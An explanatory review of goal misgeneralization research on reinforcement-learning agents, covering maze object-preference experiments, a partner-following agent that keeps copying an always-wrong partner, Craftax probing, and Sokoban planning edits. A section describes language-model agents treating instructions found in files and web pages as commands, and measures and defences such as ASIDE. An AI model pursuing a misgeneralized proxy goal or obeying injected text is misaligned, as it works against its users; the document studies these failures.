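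That conclusion goes slightly too far. In the green grid, the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in shape, so an agent that relies on this grid and reliably picks the line must be responding to shape. The channel determines which objects the agent can see, and shape can determine which of those it prefers.

The account also clearly fails in one case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red grid, and expected no ambiguity. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly between the two. The yellow line matches their target perfectly in the red grid, so something else must have led about half of them to choose the gem. The line's green component, which their target never had, may have made it look like part of the maze. The researchers suggest something similar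 for another test, in which agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, but they don't explain the split.

Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

### Training on one object, then on another

A 2026 experiment tested more broadly which new objects an agent will pursue, given everything it has trained on. Its mazes were 8 by 8 grids, drawn at 16 pixels per square so that shapes stayed recognisable. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross or a blue ring. Training used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Green, circles and hollow diamonds appeared only in the tests.

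Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then continued training on a second. The main set had 108 agents, and an extended set of 298 added training mazes with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects. Each of the 276 possible pairs gave one test environment, and every agent was tested in all of them.

To summarise the results, the researchers gave each object a score per agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If an agent scores objects A and B at V_A and V_B, then

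P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

When object A leads by 400 points, the agent chooses it about 91% of the time. Going to neither object counts as a third competitor with a score fixed at zero, so an object the agent usually ignores gets a negative score.

This only works if an agent's choices are consistent enough for one ranking to describe them. To test this, the researchers computed scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the direction of the preference correctly 89.73% of the time. The choices therefore seem to reflect fairly stable preferences, although network 5's wavering between cheese and corner might have suggested otherwise.

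Shape usually mattered more than colour, but its influence depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses far more strongly than red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls are also black. Agents trained on black objects chose by shape.

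Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. The researchers confirmed this across all the two-stage agents by comparing each with agents whose first object lacked the feature being tested.

When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and did little for the new one. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross ended up with an even stronger preference for red, and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that had started with the red cross. Training order therefore mattered when the objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

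### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

The researchers then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list *w* of ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else. Its value to the agent is

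v = φ · S**w**,

where S is a 10 by 10 table called the saliency matrix. S determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature spills over to another. Given objects *a* and *b*, the agent goes to *a* with probability

P(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for going to neither. Training on a goal pushes *w* uphill on p + τ·h(p). Here *p* is the probability of going to the goal, and *h* is an entropy term that rewards a little randomness, as the real training did.

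With a single object in the maze, every update moves *w* in the same direction, S^Tφ, and the updates stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of about 1.43, and the agent pursues it about 81% of the time when there is nothing else to pursue.

Putting the fitted numbers into this solution gives the following predictions for an agent that has trained on one object and then meets two new ones:

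| Trained on | Goes to same shape, new colour | Goes to same colour, new shape | Goes to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | blue cross, 56% | red diamond, 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | blue diamond, 29% | red cross, 35% | 36% |

The model reproduces the difference between the cross and the diamond without a general rule that shape takes priority over color, because crosses gain value faster than red does and diamonds gain it a little more slowly than red.

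It also shows why old preferences survive. A second stage of training changes *w* only enough to raise the new goal's value to 1.43. When an agent trains on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the second stage lowers the blue diamond's value only from 1.43 to about 1.17. An agent trained on the red cross alone gives the blue diamond a value of about −1.80. Offered both objects, the two-stage agent would choose the blue diamond 38% of the time and the red cross 50%.

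Shared features work the same way. Training on a red diamond moves the value of a red cross nearly halfway to where it needs to be, so the second stage has to change it only about half as much as it would in a fresh agent. The value of the blue cross, which measures how much the agent values the cross shape without the red color, ends up at about −0.79, compared with 0.57 for an agent trained only on the red cross.

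The researchers measured the model's errors by KL divergence, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, where 0 is perfect. They fitted 57 numbers, shared by all the agents, and compared the model with several alternatives:

| Model | Error on all 298 agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
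| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both stages count, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Separate score for every agent and object | 0.092 | not applicable |

The last row is a floor because it uses 7,152 numbers taken from the agents' own choices. The full model closes nearly four fifths of the gap between blind guessing and that floor. The second column is more convincing because the model predicted what the second stage would do without having seen a two-stage agent.

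Ignoring the order of training makes almost no difference in the first column. So order effects, though real, account for little of the variation, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may not capture them fully.

They report that the model correctly predicts which object the agent prefers 87.71% of the time. The figure drops to 79.03% when they count only the runs in which the agent reached one of the objects. This second calculation includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, and those are harder to predict.

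Each agent had only one random seed. The averages over many agents should still hold, but the individual cases are less certain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another red-diamond agent might have turned out differently.

### Why shape won here and colour won in 2022

The 2026 researchers attribute the strong effect of shape to the agent's convolutional network, citing earlier evidence that such networks classify by shape. But the 2022 mouse was also a convolutional network, and it followed colour, so the use of a convolutional network can't explain why the two results differ.

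The evidence for a general shape bias is also limited. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018), which they cite, trained small networks to name artificial objects. The networks learned a bias toward whichever feature determined the labels. Networks whose labels depended on shape learned to group new objects by shape, some of them after 3 examples each of 4 categories. Networks whose labels depended on colour learned a colour bias, and needed less data to do so.

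Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran an experiment closer to the gem and line test. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where these cues disagreed. Three quite different kinds of network all relied on colour far more than on any other cue. They argue that simple cues are easier to describe, so many more settings of the weights use them. By contrast, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) finds that networks rely heavily on local shape in ordinary photographs, while networks for medical images lean more on colour and those for satellite images lean more on texture.

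Better visibility may explain some of the difference, since the 2022 objects covered at most four pixels of the network's input image in the largest mazes. It can't explain all of it, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when the shapes were clear.

The colours themselves may matter more. In the 2022 test, the yellow gem shared both of its colour channels with the yellow line, while the red line shared only one, which favoured colour over shape. In the 2026 mazes, red, blue and green each use a single channel. The floor can't have been black, since the agents could see black objects on it. If it was light, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent relying on that channel would see their shape but not their colour. Nobody has tested this, but repeating the 2026 experiment with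 a black floor and no black objects would be an easy way to do so.

### Changing the object and changing the preference

Moving the cheese changes the target's location, whereas swapping the object tests which kinds of thing the mouse treats as a target. The outcome depends on the mouse as well as the scene. A mouse that finds yellow lines through the green channel will also treat a yellow gem as the target, but it won't detect a red line. If it wanders about in a maze with a red line, this isn't evidence that it can't be retargeted, because the experimenter has removed the only signal it recognises.

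Both descriptions of the corridor agent still fit this mouse, because either can include how the mouse ranks two objects that qualify as targets.

Unlike the earlier maze experiments, the second training stage changed the kind of goal by updating the weights of a network that could already navigate. The object's position was random in both stages, so only the kind of goal changed. Reward often fell when the object changed and then recovered quickly, as one would expect if the navigation skill carried over.

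In some cases the reward didn't fall at all, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. For example, an agent that still mostly pursues red can do well when the target is a red cross. So success on the new task is poor evidence that the agent now pursues the new object itself.

The agent keeps its old goal after learning the new one. In a maze with only a red cross, the agent that first trained on a blue diamond looks fully retargeted. Its old preference shows only when a blue diamond is also present, so the test maze should contain both objects. Under the model, a possible remedy is to leave the old object in the second-stage mazes without a reward, so that training would lower its value while raising the new object's.

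The ten numbers in *w* summarise what an agent will choose, but nobody has matched them to particular activations or weights in the network, so an experimenter cannot change the agent's goal by editing them.

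## Agents given two signals of the goal at once

The mice in the two-object mazes could learn the goal only from the picture. Some agents have a second source of information about the goal, such as a goal input, a record of their past rewards, or a partner who knows the task. The two sources usually agree during training, so an agent can earn full reward by relying on either one. A test in which they conflict can show which one the agent uses.

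### Goals that the goal input can't name

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where explicit conditioning, as in a goal-conditioned policy, could specify some goals but not others. They note that goal misgeneralization often comes from underspecification, meaning the training reward fits several goals equally well. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and Dorn et al. call the choice of goal "often inexplicable".

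Such a mixture could arise in the corridor, which is again a made-up case. The agent gets an input that names cell 1 or cell 5, and during training the cheese is always in the named cell. The input has no setting that means "the cheese, wherever it is". Walking to the named cell therefore earns the same reward as walking to the cheese. If the input then names cell 1 while the cheese is in cell 5, the agent might always obey the input, always go for the cheese, or do one in some corridors and the other in the rest.

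Suppose the agent goes for the cheese in 60% of these tests. It might pick at random on every run, with a 60% chance of picking the cheese. Or its choice might depend on some small feature of the corridor, such as the colour of the floor, and 60% of the test corridors have the colour that favours cheese. Both explanations predict the same average, but running the agent twice in each corridor would distinguish them. An agent that picks at random would make the same choice both times in only 52% of corridors (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that goes by the floor would do so in all of them.

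Dorn and colleagues propose an explanation of the second sort. They call it implicit goal conditioning, meaning that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as a goal input would. Network 5's reading rule, which had to select either the cheese or the corner, would be one example.

Stated that broadly, the idea almost has to be true. A trained network's weights are fixed, so if the agent goes for cheese in one corridor and follows its goal input in another, the cause must be a difference in what the network receives or chance in how the agent samples its moves. The idea is informative only if a few identifiable features predict the choice in scenes the experimenters haven't yet looked at. Mini and colleagues partly achieved this with their three distances.

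Dorn and colleagues say that they attempt an explanation and that they aim to find the features that induce one goal over another. Their paper is also short, because the NeurIPS workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning (2023) asked for final reports of four pages or fewer. So implicit goal conditioning is a useful term, but it is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established account of how these agents choose.

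### When the selecting feature is easy to name

One gridworld in *Goal Misgeneralization* is a clearer example of a scene feature that should select the goal. The agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever one of five monsters catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once they have gone. The agent sees the whole 14 by 14 grid, so it always has the information to tell whether any monsters remain.

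Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well there as one that prefers them only when it needs them. Later, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. After that, the agents trained on 25 steps still collected many shields at the expense of apples, though they did collect some apples. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

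All these agents had the same reward function and the same view of the grid. The ones trained on short episodes had rarely seen a grid without monsters, so they had little reason to learn that the choice between shields and apples should depend on the monsters. Shah and colleagues point out that training in principle gave these agents the information, because they ate some apples and never got a reward for a shield. But an agent that overvalued shields still scored well in training.

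An experimenter can test whether a feature selects a behaviour by holding the feature constant and seeing what the agent does. Shah and colleagues did this with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every tree it chops. Trees grow back more readily when more of them are standing. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree is about 26% with seven trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none, so an agent that chops the last tree will probably wait a very long time for another.

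For each number of trees *n* from 1 to 10, they ran the agent for 200 steps in a grid where a chopped tree grew back immediately, which kept the number at *n*. They then computed the agent's "affinity" for trees:

affinity = (agent's reward − random policy's reward) / (greedy policy's reward − random policy's reward).

An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more than a random policy would, and 1 means it chops as fast as a policy that always goes for the nearest wood. Partway through training, the agent still had a substantial affinity with only one to three trees left, and it wiped out the trees in most copies of the environment. By the end, the number of trees determined whether it chopped or waited, with affinity close to zero for up to six trees and rising sharply from seven. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because it scatters trees at random, whereas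 in normal running the agent has already chopped the nearest ones.

### An agent that learns the order from a partner

The reward depended on the monsters and trees in the scene. In the next case, the agent has to learn something it can't see, which it can learn from a partner or from its own rewards.

The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), in which the Cultural General Intelligence Team wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else walk it. It moves around a simulated three-dimensional world, a square 16 to 37 metres on a side with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, a program draws a random order for the spheres and doesn't tell the agent the order.

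The reward rule has three main parts:

- The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1.
- After that, the next sphere in the order earns 1.
- A wrong sphere costs 1, and the agent carries on as if that sphere were its first.

The order is a cycle, and either direction counts as correct. With *n* spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, two of which are correct, so a random guess is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

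In training, the world sometimes contained a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order and walked it. The partner came and went at random during an episode. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later version of the paper, explains that this was meant to make the agent watch the partner while it was there and remember the route for when it wasn't. The network needed a memory to do this. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, so that it would pay attention to the partner, but it got no reward for following.

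The team checked that the agent was learning from the partner, since another agent's presence might simply change how it behaves. An order and its reverse earn the same reward, so an agent that had found the order for itself would have no reason to prefer the partner's direction. The team's agent consistently followed the order in the partner's direction.

They also prove that reinforcement learning couldn't produce this skill in a small, fully visible world where the partner has no effect on the reward. An agent that could see everything that determines its reward, and had a separate table entry for each state, would learn nothing new from the partner. Unlike the cheese, which the mouse is rewarded for reaching, the partner is only evidence about which sphere comes next.

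### Following a partner in the wrong order

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with new partners, including one that moved at random and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. The worlds were 32 by 32 metres, with obstacles and five spheres. The partner stayed for the whole episode, and they ran 100 random seeds with each kind of partner.

With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. With the anti-expert, it kept following and scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting at random usually gives a score of 0 or 1, because such an agent seldom reaches a sphere. An agent must be able to get past the obstacles to enter one wrong sphere after another. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

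The agent could have learned that the anti-expert's route was wrong, because its observations included its own past reward. If the spheres are numbered 1 to 5 in the correct order, with 5 next to 1, an anti-expert that visits all of them without ever making a correct move must take the route 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, or the same route backwards or from another starting point. An agent that follows this route through the first four spheres receives rewards of +1, −1, −1 and −1.

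Those three penalties are enough to identify the order. Sphere 3 can't be next to 1 or 5, so its neighbours are 2 and 4. Sphere 5 can't be next to 3 or 2, so its neighbours are 1 and 4. The only ring that fits is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An agent that made this deduction could leave the partner after four spheres and collect 1 at every sphere from then on:

| Spheres entered | Follows the expert | Follows the anti-expert | Follows the anti-expert for four spheres, then uses the correct order |
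|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | −8 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | −18 | 14 |

These scores are calculated from the reward rule, not measured from the agent. They show that a partner who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, for anyone who can read the rewards. A much cruder rule, such as staying away from the partner after two penalties in a row, would also have avoided most of the loss.

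### Why the visible reward didn't help

In training, the partner was right whenever it was present. Following it repeatedly earned a reward of 1, so the agent's reward input never gave it a reason to stop. The penalties in the test also couldn't retrain the agent, because its weights were fixed and the penalties were only numbers in its input.

A forum post that presents these examples, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, argues that continual learning makes little difference in general, since whatever an agent does now is based on what it has learned so far. Further training would probably correct the follower in the end, because its mistakes are frequent and do little harm. The concern in the post is that other systems could do something irreversible before further training corrects them.

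Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal in two ways. In the paper's table of examples, the goal is to imitate the demonstration. In Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a short account for a wider audience, the goal is to "follow the red agent", meaning the partner. Imitation fits better, because after the partner has left, the agent still visits the spheres in the order it saw.

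The two descriptions of the corridor agent have counterparts here. In one, the agent wants to do what its partner does. In the other, it wants to visit the spheres in the correct order, which the reward was meant to teach, and wrongly believes that its partner knows that order. The anti-expert test counts somewhat against the second description, because the agent keeps acting on this belief as its own observations provide more and more evidence against it, and a belief that no evidence can change is hard to distinguish from a goal. But training may have fixed the belief in the weights, since no partner the agent met in training was ever wrong.

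It is also unclear whether the agent has a misgeneralized goal or lacks a skill. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. They list this agent's capabilities as navigating the environment and imitating another agent. They don't list working out an order by trial and error, and they report no tuning experiment for this agent. If it never learned to explore, ignoring its partner would have left it wandering among the spheres without a plan. It would still have scored better than it did, but its failure would be partly due to a lack of capability.

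As a remedy, the Cultural General Intelligence Team suggest training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it copies. A few anti-experts might not be enough, for the same reason that a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner weren't. Choosing training episodes by regret might help here too.

An experimenter could use activation edits to find where the agent combines the two signals, starting with the individual neurons that the team found to encode social information and goal states. If overwriting the remembered order makes the agent visit the spheres in a new order after its partner has gone, then the memory works as an internal goal representation, which the agent forms anew each episode by watching its partner.

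### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model receives both the goal and the scene as text. Shah and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict, using Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2021. Their prompt described a computer system that asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the answer once it knows them all. The prompt then gave ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

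Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it hadn't simply learned to ask two questions. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The description called for an immediate answer, but the system had asked something first in every example, and Gopher followed that pattern.

The problem of conflicting goal signals is more severe for language-model agents. The user sets a task, and the agent then reads files and web pages that may contain other instructions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), in which a sentence the agent should only read looks much like one it should obey.

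Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Each test case has an instruction, some data for it to work on, and a probe. The probe is a short extra request whose answer would be unlikely to appear otherwise, such as naming the day before Saturday. They run the model once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data. Then

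separation score = (cases where the model answers the probe only when it is in the instructions) / (cases where the model answers it when it is in the instructions).

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes placed in the instructions, and also answers 300 of those 800 when they are placed in the data, it scores 500/800, or 62.5%. The share it answers in the instructions, 80% in this example, matters too, because a model that ignores most requests could otherwise look good. None of the tested models separated instructions from data well. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either made little difference or made the models less useful.

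The measure is close to a retargeting experiment. It tests whether a sentence's effect on the model changes when the sentence is moved from the goal input to the scene.

*ASIDE*, a follow-up by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), builds the distinction between instructions and data into the network. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is normally the same whether the token belongs to a request or to a web page. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, which marks them as data without adding parameters. After ordinary instruction training, models with this change separated instructions from data much better and were no less useful. They also resisted misleading text in the data better, without being trained to.

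The rotation depends on the software around the model labeling the text correctly. If a user pastes a web page into the box meant for the task, the software labels the page as an instruction. Some tasks also make instructions and data hard to separate, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a file. The file is data, but the agent must follow the sentences inside it to do what the user wants.

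## Craftax and Sokoban: when the observation already reveals the next aim

The agent that learned a route from its partner needed a memory because nothing in its surroundings showed the order of the spheres. For other agents, the screen usually shows what they should do next, so it is hard to tell whether they represent an aim internally or just respond to what they see.

*Searching for Goals*, a project from the 7.0 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, ran into this problem. It set out to try Wentworth's proposal of pointing an agent's internal search at a new goal, using a small agent that plays the game Craftax.

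### A game with many aims

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. The project's author chose it because it has no single end goal and because many tasks depend on others. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The same survival, combat and navigation skills serve many tasks. If small agents ever learn a general search with a slot for the current goal, a game like this is a reasonable place to look for it.

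The agent is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it reads a buffer of its past observations. It has about 5 million weights, and the author trained it for 1 billion steps. It has no goal input, so its current goal must come from its weights and observations.

The author guessed that the agent might keep track of its current aim in its activations. The forum version of the write-up, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, lists four candidates for what that aim might be:

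- the next achievement the agent will complete
- the next type of item it will gather
- the next item it will craft
- the next square it will interact with.

### Linear probes and the observation baseline

To look for these aims, the author used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. If *g* is the list of activations and **w**ₖ is the probe's list of weights for answer *k*, the probe gives each answer the score

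lₖ = **w**ₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score.

A made-up network has two activations, *g* = (2, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 0) for "wood" and (0, 1.5) for "stone". The scores are 2 for wood and 1.5 for stone, so the probe predicts that the agent will gather wood next. An experimenter can also steer the network by using the probe's weights to edit its activations. Adding the stone weights to *g* gives (2, 2.5), which raises the stone score to 3.75 and leaves the wood score at 2. The probe now predicts stone, but the agent will go for stone only if the rest of the network uses the stone direction to choose actions.

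A probe can also succeed even if the network doesn't represent any aim. An agent with no wood and no pickaxe has to gather wood before it can mine stone, coal or iron. Its observation includes its inventory, and its activations will retain some of that information. The probe itself can then learn the rule "no wood and no pickaxe, so wood next".

The control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network must have done part of the prediction of what comes next. If the two do equally well, the activation probe's accuracy is not evidence of what the network has worked out.

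In Craftax, probes on the agent's activations were accurate for the four candidate aims, but so were probes on the raw observation. Steering with the probes' weights didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The author concludes that the agent's activations contain no more information about goals than its observation does, and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the probes. A probe on the corridor agent's variable *m* would read the cheese's cell perfectly, but so would a probe on the picture of the corridor, because the cheese is visible there. The corridor agent would therefore fail to beat the observation baseline, even though it has the kind of variable the author was looking for. Beating the baseline is good evidence of internal computation, but a tie doesn't show whether the agent has such a variable.

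The failed steering is better evidence, since overwriting *m* did redirect the corridor agent. But a steering edit can fail because the probe found a direction that merely correlates with the agent's aim, or because the edit was too weak. The agent also gets a fresh observation at every step, which may push it back towards its usual choice.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that probing for goals also assumes that someone can list the goals and specify them well enough to probe for them. The Craftax agent might sort its options differently, for example by danger or distance, and a probe for "next item crafted" would then only roughly capture what the agent represents.

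### Copying weights from agents with other rewards

The author next looked for goals in the weights. Earlier work on language models had found that copying a small share of a fine-tuned model's weights into the original model could recover much of the benefit of the fine-tuning. The Craftax version had three steps:

1. Train the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, while heavily penalising changes to its weights.
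2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy only the most changed ones into the original agent.
3. Run this agent for 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

Each of the twelve new rewards depended on only one activity, such as hunting cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) from the fine-tuned agent was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward. So few were needed partly because the penalty on changes pushes training toward a solution that leaves most weights nearly untouched. It is still striking that such solutions exist for all these rewards.

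The author then checked whether the changed weights belong to particular goals. Across five fine-tuning runs on the same reward with different random seeds, a significant share of the 25,000 most changed weights were the same in all five. If each run's 25,000 weights were instead picked at random from 5,000,000, the expected number common to all five would be about 0.00002 (5,000,000 × 0.005⁵).

But chance is a weak comparison. Some weights may change a lot under any reward, perhaps because they strongly influence the agent's actions. The sets for different rewards did overlap notably, especially for related tasks such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. A more informative test would use one measure to compare how much the sets overlap for the same reward and for different rewards.

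The best evidence that the sets of weights are separate comes from combining them. When the author copied the weights for two rewards into the original agent at once, averaging any that were in both sets, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

*Searching for Goals* calls these results inconclusive. The copied weights might evaluate how well an action serves a given goal, or they might strengthen direct associations between situations and actions, so that training on coal only reinforces the agent's existing coal-gathering habits. The author favours the second reading and describes the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, with no general long-range reasoning that one could direct at a new goal.

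This is plausible, although the experiment doesn't test for planning directly. A chain of reflexes could produce a torch without a plan, even though the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table and can't mine coal without a stone pickaxe. Each step changes the inventory, and the new inventory can trigger the next step. The accurate observation probes make this more believable, because an agent has little need to store a plan if a linear rule can usually predict the next step from the observation.

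The weights are also far from being a goal slot. Getting them required writing a new reward and training on it for 50 million steps, 5% of the original training. With a goal slot, an experimenter could have put in a new goal directly. All twelve rewards also rewarded things that were already useful in the normal game, so the agent probably knew how to do them. A reward for something the agent had no earlier reason to do would test whether its skills can serve an unfamiliar goal.

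The author suggests that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned goals about nearly anything from their training text. The Craftax experiments provide no evidence either way.

### What probes found in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In the version these researchers studied, the agent sees the whole board, including the targets.

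Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent whose three layers run three times before each move. Like the maze network, the agent keeps a rough map of the board in its channels, but it also has a memory that carries over between moves. They trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of how the game works.

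They probed every square of the board for the direction in which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either label could also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does over the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after watching it play.

Here the probes on the activations did far better than the probes on the raw board. The board contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, but a linear rule can't solve it. The agent's network had computed the solution, and the probes could decode it from the activations. Together, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

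So the Sokoban result differs from the Craftax one partly because the probes predict different things. The current scene often makes it obvious which item the Craftax agent will gather next, but not which way a Sokoban box will leave a square, if it ever does. A probe for what the Craftax agent will do much later might also have beaten the baseline. The Sokoban probes beat the baseline on the agent's plan, but a probe for the location of the targets would not, because the targets are visible on the board.

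Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent for about 2 billion steps. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, and that its plan improves faster while it does so. Walking in circles lowers the agent's reward but gives the network extra time to compute before a push it can't undo.

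### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and found that the plan can be read directly from individual channels in the network, without a probe. When a "box right" channel is high at some square, a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels and counted 59 of them among the network's 96 channels.

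They tested this by erasing the values that channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds its plan in roughly four steps:

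1. Filters that detect objects on the board raise the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last part, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

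Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this agent is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it runs its own search. In 2024 they had reported, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by comparing several plans. The later evidence of paths competing for a square is a good reason to revise that finding, though this is a looser comparison than a chess program's scoring of complete lines of play.

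### Edits that change the route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and for as long as necessary they also added the direction that starts the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size:

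| Edited layer | Agent takes longer walk | Same, random directions | Agent pushes box the longer way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often in some cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. Their results also varied widely from one direction to another. The probe directions did much better in every comparison, so the agent uses the plan that the probes read.

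Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder test in 2024, using difficult standard levels and changing single steps of the plan. Instead of adding the probe's whole direction *p* to the activations *h*, they made the smallest change that raised its score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

They ran this with several probes, two of which predicted which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next. The F1 score in the table measures how well each probe predicts, on a scale up to 100. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked:

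| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicts the next box fairly well, but editing along its direction has almost no effect, so the network probably doesn't use that direction to choose a box. Steering with an accurate probe can fail even in an agent that plans, which is a reason to be cautious about the Craftax result too.

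Editing path channels directly worked better than editing with probes. In the 2025 experiments, changing the box channels produced a different move in 86.3% of cases, and changing the channels that hold only the agent's next move did so in up to 99.7%. The higher number is less interesting for retargeting because editing the next move is more or less choosing the agent's action for it, as with the maze network's channel that pushes the mouse up.

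### Does a new plan mean a new goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A goal is what the plan is for, and the same goal can have many plans. In the experiment with two routes, the researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent still put every box on a target.

The rewards show this too. A Sokoban agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 per step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A ten-step detour would lower that only slightly, to 10, and the agent would still finish the level.

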